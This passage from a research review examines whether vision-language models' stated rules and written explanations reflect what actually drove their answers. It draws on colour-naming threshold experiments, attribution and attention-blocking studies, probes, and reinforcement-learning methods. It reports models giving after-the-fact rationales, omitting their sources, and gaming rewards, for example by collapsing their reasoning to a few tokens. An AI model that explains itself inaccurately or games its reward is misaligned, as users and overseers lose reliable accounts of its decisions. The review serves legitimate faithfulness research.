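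*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that models name identical colours differently depending on the object, so the object's influence isn't limited to half-coloured drawings.

### Rules that change with the image

A threshold that applies to any object shouldn't depend on which drawing the model is shown when it states the threshold, but the stated thresholds did. For familiar objects, Qwen's average threshold rose from about 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when colour covered it completely. Based on the first threshold, one would expect Qwen to call a 40% red apple red, but based on the second, one would expect "white".

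The thresholds that models stated before getting an image necessarily stayed the same, because there was no image to influence them. Yet the models followed these stable rules least often. The table above also shows that a model with more stable thresholds does not always follow them better, since Opus changed its thresholds more than either GPT-5 model but broke them less.

The researchers illustrate both problems with one apple, which was 10% red, and four responses from Opus, the model that followed its rules best:

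| When Opus stated the rule | Its estimate of the red area | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same reply as the colour | none reported | 30% | Red |
| After seeing the apple, before naming the colour | 15–25% | 30% | Red |
| After naming the colour | 10–15% | 75% | White |
| Before seeing the apple | 30–40% | 65% | White |

The first two answers break the rule and the last two follow it. Opus justified the 75% threshold as an industry standard, but it gave that number after answering "white", and any threshold above 10% would have fitted. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of how Opus decided. A rule that a model writes after the fact is informative only when someone applies it to new drawings, especially ones where a different rule would give a different answer.

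### Whether the models misjudge the coverage

A model might break its stated rule only because it overestimates how much of the image is red. To check this, Nemitz and colleagues asked the models in a separate prompt what percentage of the pixels had the colour. Opus and GPT-5-mini gave figures close to the truth, while Haiku and Qwen consistently overestimated. Haiku and Qwen may therefore have broken their rules partly because they misjudged coverage. The paper's summary overstates these two models' accuracy when it describes vision-language models as excellent estimators of coverage.

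That explanation is much weaker for GPT-5-mini. The models also broke their rules most often when coverage was well below their thresholds, where a small error in estimating it would not matter. But a model that estimates coverage accurately in one prompt may still have misjudged it when it named the colour. Opus was among the best estimators, yet one of its responses put the red area at 30% to 40% for the apple with 10% coverage.

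### People and their thresholds

The researchers recruited 183 people online and excluded ten for careless answers. Each of the remaining 173 set a threshold once, with a slider, and named the colour of 90 drawings. Some set the threshold before the drawings and others afterwards. The table compares the average threshold people stated with the coverage at which they actually began to name the colour:

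| | Threshold set first | Threshold set last |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 60% | 52% |
| Acted on | 33% | 26% |
| Difference in points | 27 | 26 |

People treated familiar objects and plain shapes alike, whatever the colour, but they acted on thresholds about half as high as the ones they stated. When coverage was 50%, about 30% of their answers followed their stated rules. For GPT-5-mini on familiar objects, the lowest rate was about 40% according to the paper's results, but below 20% according to its discussion section. At the coverage levels where each did worst, people may have broken their rules as often as GPT-5-mini did.

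Nemitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people follow their rules but overestimate how much colour they see. If a drawing that is 33% red looks 60% red, a person with a threshold of 60% will call it red and believe they are following their rule. The researchers also point out that people who set their thresholds first stated higher ones and needed more colour before calling a drawing red. This does suggest that stating a rule made people stricter. But two group averages can move together even if individuals don't follow their own thresholds, and individual thresholds varied widely. The evidence would be more convincing if the people with the highest thresholds had also needed the most colour, but the researchers don't report whether they did.

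The overestimation would also have to be very large. Nemitz and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Chan and Wang in which people overestimated coverage by 10% to 20%. Even if the 20% means percentage points, a drawing that is 33% red would look 53% red, still short of 60%.

Other research on perception gives them only limited support. Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays*, briefly showed people grids of 100 squares and asked what percentage were filled. When the filled squares were in random positions, much like the patches in the apple drawings, people tended to underestimate shares near 40%. Xiong and colleagues excluded errors of more than 15 points from their main experiment on random grids, which could hide some large overestimates, but those errors made up only about 11% of responses. Goldstone (1993), in *Feature distribution and biased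 estimation of visual displays*, found that people overestimate how common a feature is when it appears in clusters, but the patches in the apple drawings formed clusters only by chance. Nemitz and colleagues also cite Warden, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*, but that study measured how much people exaggerate the differences among circles, not how they judge the area a colour covers.

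The answer options suggest another explanation. People had to choose between white, the added colour and a third colour that wasn't in the drawing. Someone looking at an apple with red patches over 40% of it may know that most of it is white, but click "red" because choosing white seems like not answering. That person would be knowingly breaking the rule, much as GPT-5 did with its apple.

Asking people to estimate the coverage of each drawing would help to settle this. Someone with a threshold of 60% who calls a 40% red apple red is following their rule if they estimate that it is 65% red, but not if they estimate 40%. Nemitz and colleagues asked the models for such estimates but report none from people, so they have ruled out misjudged coverage for some models but have not confirmed it for people.

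### Applying one standard to both

People look much more consistent when the researchers judge them by the thresholds they acted on, with over 80% of their answers faithful at every level of coverage. But the researchers worked out these thresholds from the same answers, so a high score shows only that people switched from "white" to the colour at a fairly steady point. Suppose a model states a threshold of 50% but names the colour whenever coverage is 10% or more. It breaks its stated rule at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, yet it would score 100% against the threshold it acted on. The researchers apply this more lenient standard to people but not to the models.

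On plain shapes, the models' colour choices were similar to people's. If overestimating coverage excuses a person who states 60% but acts on 33%, it should also excuse a model such as Haiku that overestimates coverage on these shapes. It is a weaker excuse for familiar objects, because a general tendency to overestimate colour should affect an apple and a pentagon equally.

The difference between objects and shapes is therefore the best evidence that models and people behave differently here, and it doesn't depend on why people misstate their thresholds. But people and models may not have been answering quite the same question. People had a "white" button, whereas the models' prompt apparently offered no options. Asked for the colour of a banana in a blank line drawing, a model might answer "yellow" because it interprets the question as being about bananas in general. Giving the models the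 same three options would show how much of the difference remains.

The models had the easier task in one respect. People who set their threshold first had to remember it through 90 drawings, but in three of the four set-ups, the model's rule was either in its input or earlier in the same reply when it named the colour.

### What people know about their own choices

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, and so are right only when the real cause is also a plausible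 one. Balasubramanian and colleagues made a similar guess about why models mention a bird's background but not the thickness of a box. The similarity is a reason not to treat an omitted cue as a sign of deceit, or as a defect that only machines have. But the shoppers had not stated a rule before they chose, so their behavior doesn't excuse a model that writes down a threshold and then doesn't apply it. The similarity also doesn't make a model's explanation any more reliable for someone who has to act on it.

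People can also do much better than the shoppers did. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, then say how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and weights calculated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also described their own decision-making more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they knew something the choices alone didn't reveal. GPT-5-mini would probably fail that comparison on familiar objects, because an observer who saw only its answers would put its threshold at around 10%. That estimate would predict its next answer better than a stated threshold of 50%.

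## Measuring the use of the image inside the model

Researchers can compare a vision-language model's explanations with measurements, much as Morris and colleagues did with people's accounts of their choices. They can calculate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer and to its explanation, or look for traces of the image in the model's internal states. This can reveal influences that can't be detected from the answers alone. For example, a model that answers "Lisbon" with or without the photo may still have used the photo when it was provided.

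### Dividing the credit between image and text

Shapley values are one way to calculate contributions. In game theory, they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the input, and the payout is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

Suppose a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 10% with no input, 40% with only a question about yellow trams, 50% with only the photo, and 90% with both. How much each input adds depends on which comes first:

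| Order | Question adds | Photo adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then photo | 30 points | 50 points |
| Photo, then question | 40 points | 40 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 points | 45 points |

This method handles redundant evidence better than removing one input at a time. If either input alone had raised the probability to 90%, removing just one would leave it at 90%, but each would still have a Shapley value of 40 points.

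Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, applied the method to four models with 7 billion parameters, released between October 2023 and August 2024. They treated every text token and image patch as a player. Because the number of possible combinations doubles with each player, they estimated the values from a random sample. For outputs longer than one token, they averaged the contributions over all the tokens. The image's share is then

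image share = (sum of absolute contributions of patches) / (sum of absolute contributions of patches and text tokens)

Their self-consistency score, CC-SHAP, compares the contributions to the answer with the contributions to the explanation. It is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows results for 100 general questions about photos, with explanations that the models gave after answering:

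| Model | Image share, answer | Image share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 0.43 |

All four models used the image more when explaining their answers than when giving them, including when they wrote their reasoning before the answer. On a benchmark where models choose the caption that fits a photo, the average CC-SHAP score was slightly negative for the three older models and 0.12 for mPLUG-Owl3.

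Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image to explain an answer it had reached largely without it. The explanation may be made up afterwards to justify the answer. A more innocent possibility is that a one-word answer about a tram's colour needs far fewer image patches than a description of the street.

The image share also doesn't measure how much of the evidence was visual. A model needs the question "What colour is the tram?" to identify what to report, but the colour itself comes entirely from the photo. If removing either one makes the right answer equally unlikely, each gets half the credit. BakLLaVA's 13% therefore doesn't mean that 87% of its evidence was in the text.

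Attribution methods can themselves misrepresent the model. Hiding patches creates unnatural inputs, just as black masks do, and averaging over tokens gives "the" as much weight as "tram". Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they can't show that averaging is the best choice, and they claim to measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest already had the most consistent explanations.

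They also ran older tests that edit the input or the reasoning, which gave contradictory results on the free-form questions. Three models scored 100% on the test that inserts mistakes into their reasoning but 0% on the test that paraphrases it. The first test counts a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, and the second as a sign of unfaithfulness. The wording of a free-form answer can change after any edit, so a model can pass one test and fail the other for the same reason. CC-SHAP avoids this problem, but it took about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

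### Blocking access to the image during writing

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, measured when a model needs the image. The researchers blocked the attention connection between new tokens and the visual tokens from a chosen layer, or from a chosen point in the response, but kept everything the model had already computed. The effect is

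loss = accuracy with the connection − accuracy without it

Moving the starting point showed the boundary after which blocking no longer mattered. The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, counted objects in computer-generated scenes and photos.

When the model answered directly, blocking the answer tokens' connection to the image caused no observed loss. Blocking the question tokens' connection did cause a loss if the block began before about layer 44 for the scenes or layer 24 for the photos. The question tokens apparently already held the image information the model needed before it wrote anything. This supports the worry that a model can settle on an answer before it gives its first reason.

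When the model reasoned in writing, however, blocking access during the writing lowered its accuracy. For the scenes, a block starting at the 32nd token lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as one starting at the first, and a block starting at the 64th had little effect. For the photos, the loss had faded by the 32nd token. Blocking caused no loss when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the effect. The answers therefore seem to have depended on what happened during the writing, although reasoning didn't make the model more accurate on the photos.

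The point after which blocking the model's access to the image causes no observed loss of accuracy depends on what the model has written. In one task, the model first identified which quarter of a scene contained a certain object, then counted the objects of a given colour there. Blocking access before it had written the other objects' colours lowered its accuracy, but there was no observed loss once it had written the colours it needed.

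A block could affect the answers just by disrupting the model, so Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored image information with that of a recoloured scene. The model's answers shifted towards the count in the new scene only when the replacement came before the model had written the colours. As a control, the researchers recoloured an object in another part of the scene, which caused no clear loss of accuracy. This effect of timing may also explain the VisualSwap results, in which models mostly kept to their earlier reasoning after the image was replaced.

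A reader can't judge from the text how much a model still depends on the image. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning with and without giving the model access to the image while it processed the question. They then blocked access to the image for the rest of the response. With one set of texts, the block lowered performance by 6 percentage points when the model had had access during the question and by 14 when it had not. With another set, the drops were 16 and 36 points.

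A loss of zero doesn't prove that the model never used the image, because earlier states still contain information from it and other pathways may compensate. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that models don't always need continuous access to every visual token during long reasoning. The experiments on written colours covered only one model and artificial scenes.

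### Attention that fades

Attention weights are easier to measure than the effects of blocking but harder to interpret, because attention to a region doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often delay direct attention to the image until they give the answer, though larger models spread it more evenly. In the tests by Osaka and colleagues, however, late access to the image mattered least. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't strictly conflict.

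The same caution applies to the internal analysis of SPD-Faith Bench, a collection of nearly identical image pairs that Lv and colleagues made by recolouring, removing or moving objects. In one part of the benchmark, each pair has two to five differences, which the model has to describe. GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of these pairs, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for grounding, which measures agreement with the actual differences.

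To find the cause, Lv and colleagues tracked attention in Qwen2.5-VL. In the early layers, much of the attention went to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, and attention to the image fell further as the model wrote. The researchers attribute missed differences between images to this pattern. They also compared the model's internal states when it was asked if two images were the same with its states when it was asked if they were different. When the model contradicted itself, the states diverged more in the deep layers, and the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, altered the states more.

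Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that stored knowledge was overriding the image, but a difficult pair of images could cause both the unusual states and the contradiction. A decline in attention to the image may also be harmless if the model has already written down the visual details it needs.

Their correction, SAGE, changes the computation without retraining the model. It strengthens attention to the image and weakens the feed-forward parts when they disagree with the attention parts. It also compares the model's scores for each possible next token with and without a mask over the region that seems most relevant:

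final score = original score + 0.5 × max(0, original score − masked score)

The word "red" gets a boost, for example, if masking the object makes "red" less likely.

SAGE raised the consistency of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers from 38.2% to 43.8% and its reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%. Both gains were larger than those of the five other methods compared, but both scores stayed below 50%. The masking step should tie the model's words more closely to the image, but it doesn't ensure that they reflect what led to the answer.

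### Looking for answers that bypass the image

Since models can describe images that nobody supplied, they may also ignore images they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this with probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict something from a model's internal states.

They first asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. The "mirage-like" label is weak evidence that the model ignored the image, because the question and the image can independently lead to the same answer.

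To keep the probes from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They then paired responses that were about the same image but had different labels. On three sets of medical and university-level questions, simple probes of the states between layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes always did better than this classifier, but sometimes only slightly, as with Ovis2.5-2B on one medical benchmark (68.0% against 66.7%).

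Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's states with and without the image, and was correct up to 97% of the time. This result may be partly circular, because the researchers had used the model's response without the image to assign the label. If the states included that response, the probe may simply have detected whether the model had declined to answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirage-like answers arise in two ways. A model may answer from patterns in the question, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. Their main evidence is that the probes did best on radiology questions, where the question text made the correct answer less likely on average. This is weak evidence for a false image, since patterns in a question can also point to a wrong answer. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and their evidence correlational.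 If they are right, removing predictable questions from a benchmark would address only the first cause.

### Encoding the evidence without following it

When a model says a five-legged horse in a photo has four legs, it may have failed to register the extra leg, or it may have registered it and answered from general knowledge. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They trained an image generator, using only ordinary photos, to redraw photos from a model's final-layer visual tokens. They gave three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Between 93% and 98% of the redrawn pictures had the altered number, although the models almost never reported it. The generator had not trained on such animals, so it is unlikely to have invented the change.

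Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ten models. The models that called a blue banana yellow encoded the visual evidence as strongly as those that answered correctly. A model can therefore write in its explanation that the banana is yellow even though it has encoded the right colour.

Li and colleagues also tested whether six models could choose between the image and their own knowledge. They asked each question twice, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower in a desert, the right answers are "desert" and "cityscape". A model got credit only if it favoured the right answer both times. A model that ignored the instructions would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

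The average was 14.7%. The separate averages for the two instructions imply that the models favoured the image's answer under both instructions for about 31% of the questions and the usual answer under both for about 54%. They tended to follow the image for colour and size, but to rely on their own knowledge for setting, number and weight.

This dependence on the subject may explain why other studies disagree about which source models usually follow. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports that images, such as one of a blue strawberry, often override knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also finds that models tend to follow the image, and that answering from knowledge depends on a small set of attention heads, the units within a layer that each direct attention separately. But *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) found that the eleven open models it tested often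 followed their knowledge over the image. Removing the heads that carry image information made the models answer from knowledge. Strengthening those heads restored the image's answer for only 12% to 33% of the images that knowledge had overridden.

Li and colleagues found that they could also shift the balance by steering, which means editing a model's internal state directly. If h is the state at a certain layer and u is a learned direction of length 1, the edit is

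h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Steering replaces the part of the model's state that lies along the direction u with a constant c. One value of c makes the model favour the image, and another makes it favour knowledge. With no instruction in the prompt, steering raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction gave 5.9%. Fine-tuning the models with instructions gave a higher score, 52.7%.

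Replacing the image with a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by desert" raised the untrained models' score to 43.4%. They were about as good at ignoring a sentence as at ignoring an image, but they followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the image only 45.7%. The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer outright. The result still fits the earlier finding that models often follow a written claim over a clear photo.

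### When a probe finds information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's states, not that the model uses it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, demonstrated the difference with questions about where one object is relative to another. They trained probes to find the right answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's states, then replaced each photo with a grey blank and asked the model again:

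| Question | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy with photo | Model accuracy with blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below", where the photo did not change the model's accuracy. On "in front or behind", the model did worse with the photo than without it, which suggests that it used a real visual cue in reverse. Results were similar when the researchers used an unrelated photo instead of a blank grey image, so the oddness of the blank image doesn't explain them. The same three patterns appeared across 14 models.

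Steering was just as misleading. When Liao and colleagues strengthened the signal for "above or below", accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79%, but the same edit raised it by almost as much when the photo was blank. The gain is therefore not good evidence that the edit gave the model access to unused visual knowledge.

They conclude that the probe had detected the model's habit of answering "above". A habit alone can't explain an accuracy of 94.1%, because always giving the more common answer, "below", would be right only about 69% of the time. The object names may have helped, since a lamp is usually above a table. Or the states may have contained visual information that the model didn't use. Training the probe on states from blank images would help distinguish these explanations.

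A blank image would also be a useful check on the steering by Li and colleagues. Their main score only compares two answers, and the one the image supports is always the unusual one. A direction that made unusual answers more likely could raise the score without making the model rely more on the image. If steering still favoured "desert" with a blank image in place of the Eiffel Tower photo, the learned direction would not be specific to visual evidence.

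## How training changes the match between explanation and evidence

Steering changes a model's behaviour only while someone applies it, whereas training changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues blamed useless image crops on rewards based only on the answer and the format. Such rewards also do not penalise written explanations that are false or that omit the evidence behind the answer.

### What a reward for the right answer leaves open

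Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A response earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, and 1 if the answer was also correct. GRPO then compares each response with the others that the model gave to the same question:

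advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a photo of a street in Lisbon. Two answer "Lisbon", one citing a tram that is in the photo and the other citing a shop sign that isn't. The other two answer "Porto". If all four follow the format, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the response that cites the invented sign as much as the one that cites the real tram.

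*Evidence-RL* (2026) expresses the same problem in terms of information. If S is the reward and G records whether the answer came from the visual evidence, then for a reward based only on text

I(S; G | question, answer) = 0

When the reward depends only on the answer, two responses that give the same answer to the same question get the same reward, regardless of how the model reached it. Over many questions, though, a model that uses the image will be correct more often, unless the answers can be worked out from the questions alone. Rewarding correct answers can therefore train a model to use the image, but only as far as the training questions require it.

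### Reasoning that ends in a different answer

Zhao and colleagues used questions about counting and spatial relations to test five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They either added a misleading caption to the question or started the model's reasoning with a false sentence, much as Lyu and colleagues did. A language model then judged whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Zhao and colleagues call this agreement "faithfulness", but acknowledge that it doesn't show what produced the answer.

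Both kinds of misleading text lowered accuracy substantially. After a false opening sentence, many correct answers contradicted the conclusion of the reasoning before them. The models that best resisted the misleading text also contradicted themselves most, even on ordinary questions. Adding an "I'm not sure" option didn't solve the problem, because the models seldom chose it and their accuracy usually fell.

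Other results suggest that the answers depended only weakly on the written reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an empty remark, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, which requires several steps, two models improved by more than 5 points. The probability that the model SpaceR assigned to the right answer on the plain question also strongly predicted whether it would answer correctly after a false opening. When a question it got right after the false opening was compared with one it got wrong, the first had the higher probability 94.5% of the time. The figure was 63.7% for Vision-R1, which followed the false reasoning more often.

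Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning agreed with their answers more often. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how open models are currently trained. That may be right, but the closed models probably also differ in size and training data. The false-opening test also differed, because the researchers could only instruct the closed models to begin with the false sentence.

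Consistent reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. Given a photo of four bananas and a caption saying there were none, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four in its reasoning, then treated the caption as a premise and answered zero. The explanation shows that the wrong answer came from the caption.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 questions on counting and spatial relations, and tested it at intervals. During training, accuracy rose, but the reasoning often agreed less with the answers. The size of this effect is uncertain, because runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes varied more than runs with different data. Reinforcement learning may also affect other properties differently, since the models trained with it acknowledged planted cues most often in tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues.

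### More correct answers, even with the wrong image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions from four benchmarks. One version had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one on text-only medical questions and the other on medical questions with images. Each model answered every question three times, once with the correct image, once with a blank grey image and once with a random image from the same benchmark.

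| | No medical training | Trained on text | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Correct with a blank image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Correct with a random image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Answer differed between the right and random images | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Same answer for both images, among responses with a visual claim | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

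Training with images produced only nine more correct answers out of 400, which could easily be chance. The number of answers that changed with the image fell by 34, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The clearest evidence comes from PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose questions the third model had trained on. The third model was more accurate than the original model with the right image (57% against 50%), but its lead was larger with a blank image (48% against 29%). It had apparently learned patterns in the questions and answer options, as the small text-only model did with chest X-ray questions in the study by Asadi and colleagues.

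Zafar and colleagues overstate their result when they say that 60.2% of this model's answers ignored the image entirely. Two different scans can have the same correct answer, for example when the question is whether the liver is normal. Fewer changed answers can also mean that a model is steadier. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, the share of answers that changed fell from 43% to 29% after training with images, but the loss of accuracy from a random image grew from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in sensitivity to the image. But with 29 answers in 100 changing and a net loss of 17 correct ones, most of the changes must have been from right to wrong. The model may just have made fewer arbitrary changes after training.

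The last row of the table is more useful for judging explanations. About 70% of responses contained a visual claim that was not in the question, such as a description of a lesion. Among the third model's responses with such a claim, 60.9% had the same answer for both images, which is almost the same as the rate for all its responses. The presence of a visual claim therefore did not indicate that the answer depended on the image.

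In one example, the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The model trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. The model trained with images declined to give a definite answer, so training with images did not always make the model worse.

### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

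Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the contradictions by changing the reward. A language model checked each response during training, and a correct answer earned credit only if the reasoning supported it. This kept the reasoning and the answers in agreement, but training required much more computation because of the extra checks.

In separate runs, captions or opening sentences were added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, and half of these additions were true and half false. This made the model much better at resisting misleading captions, but its reasoning still grew less consistent with its answers.

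Combining the two remedies made training unstable. In one test, the caption wrongly labeled the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery. The model trained with both remedies copied the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained only with the added captions wrote its own description of the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

The researchers suspect that true captions caused this. Copying a true caption gives a correct answer and reasoning that agrees with it, so it easily earns the full reward. The response about celery is consistent, but it makes a false claim and doesn't mention the caption. A reward for consistency can therefore encourage a model to leave out its source.

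### Hiding the evidence during training

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, rewarded a model for answering only when the evidence was visible. They used three versions of each training image:

- The original image, for which the model should mark the relevant regions and answer correctly.
- A version with the relevant regions masked, for which it should answer "unknown".
- A version with irrelevant regions masked, for which it should still answer correctly.

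The third version keeps the model from learning to decline whenever it detects a mask. To build a set of about 100,000 images, the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL list the things each question was about, then used software to find those things and any text in each image.

The reward has three parts:

reward = answer + λ₁ × format + λ₂ × regions

The regions term rises when the model's boxes overlap relevant regions and falls when they overlap irrelevant ones. When the evidence is masked, the answer term penalises any guess, with the largest penalty for a correct one. This penalty makes sense if the mask removes all the evidence. But if the mask covers a shop sign and leaves the tiled façades visible, a model that correctly infers "Lisbon" from the tiles gets the largest penalty even though it used real evidence.

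The main test has 1,500 questions for which people marked the relevant regions. The score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and requires both a well-placed box and a correct answer:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Box and answer score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 52.5% |
| Examples, including masked images | 2.9 | 57.0% |
| The same, then rewards for answer and format | 20.9 | 56.8% |
| The same, with rewards for declining and for regions | 35.5 | 60.8% |

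The third row is surprising because the boxes improved greatly without a reward for their position. The model writes its boxes before its answer, so choosing a better region may have helped it answer. Rewarding correct answers can therefore change the evidence a model cites.

When the marked evidence was masked, the fully trained model declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT and 33.1% for DeepEyes, two rival models. When given a different image, it declined 61.4% of the time, so it wasn't merely recognising masks. But it still answered more than a third of the time without the evidence.

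These tests closely match the training, which rewarded the model for placing boxes correctly and for declining when the evidence was masked. The accuracy gains are less circular. The trained model beat the original on all 15 benchmarks, so it can't have achieved its results by refusing most questions, a risk in Ahmed and colleagues' training. On ScienceQA, however, the full reward gave lower accuracy than the simpler one (83.6% compared with 85.9%).

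DeFacto made the model locate its cited evidence more accurately and probably made its answers depend more on the regions that people had marked. It is less clear whether the answers depended on the boxes the model itself cited. In the video tests by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, masking correctly placed boxes often made no more difference than masking random ones.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

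Evidence-RL builds a test of this kind into the training itself. For each answer, the researchers replace the visual tokens in one region with the average of nearby tokens and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

s(region) = log P(answer | original image) − log P(answer | image without the region)

They do this for a region that probably contains the evidence and for three other regions of equal size, which serve as matched controls. The margin is

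m = tanh( (s(evidence) − average s of controls) / standard deviation of controls )

It is positive when the answer depends more on the evidence than on the controls. The reward is then

reward = answer score × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1 × m

Suppose removing the tram lowers the log probability of "Lisbon" by 2.0, while removing each of three controls lowers it by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The margin is almost 1, and a correct answer receives its full score. If removing the tram lowers the log probability by only 0.4, the margin is −0.46 and the same correct answer receives almost no score. With just three controls the estimate is rough, and a small difference can produce a large margin if the controls happen to have similar effects.

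In one example, two responses gave the correct answer "4" when asked about a vehicle's wheels. The first assumed two at the front and two at the back, as on an ordinary car, and received a reward of 0.11. The second found one at the front, two at the back and a spare, and received 0.78.

The training set had 15,314 questions about photos in which people had outlined the objects. Nobody marked the evidence for each question, so using the outlined object as the evidence was only a guess. In a check on counting questions before training, removing the outlined object had a larger effect than removing the controls 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reward must therefore penalise many answers that relied on good evidence elsewhere in the photo.

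Training raised the average accuracy of four models across nine benchmarks by 1.3 to 11.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, rising from 62.5% to 73.8%. The same training with rewards only for correct answers lowered its accuracy to 61.2%. The gain may be overstated, because the untrained Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B have the same listed score on one benchmark, 46.44%. That looks like a copying error, and the version rewarded only for correct answers scored 72.9% there.

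These benchmarks don't use the margin from training, so this evaluation is less circular than DeFacto's. But accuracy is only indirect evidence of what the answers depended on. The most relevant benchmark is FREAK, which uses pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a toothbrush with a single row of bristles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on FREAK rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, which suggests that the model relied more on the pictures.

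Accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points on average after training. Some of the trained behaviour is debatable, though. One question, shown with a blank image, asked whether the mass of a cement truck was 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, and the trained one answered that it couldn't tell from the image. The researchers regard this as the intended behaviour, but the question can be answered without an image.

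The standard version scores only the final answer. The researchers also tried a version that rewarded the whole written reasoning for depending on the evidence, averaged over its tokens. The model raised this average by dropping words that didn't depend on the object. On counting questions, its reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 in the standard version. For example, when asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2".

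Shortening the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. The average gain on Qwen3.5-9B was 10.6 points with the shortened reasoning and 11.3 with the standard version, and the shortened version did better on FREAK. The longer explanations therefore seem to have contributed little to most answers. The standard version probably makes answers depend more on the evidence, but its reward doesn't measure whether the explanation is true or names that evidence.

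### Correcting false descriptions as the model writes

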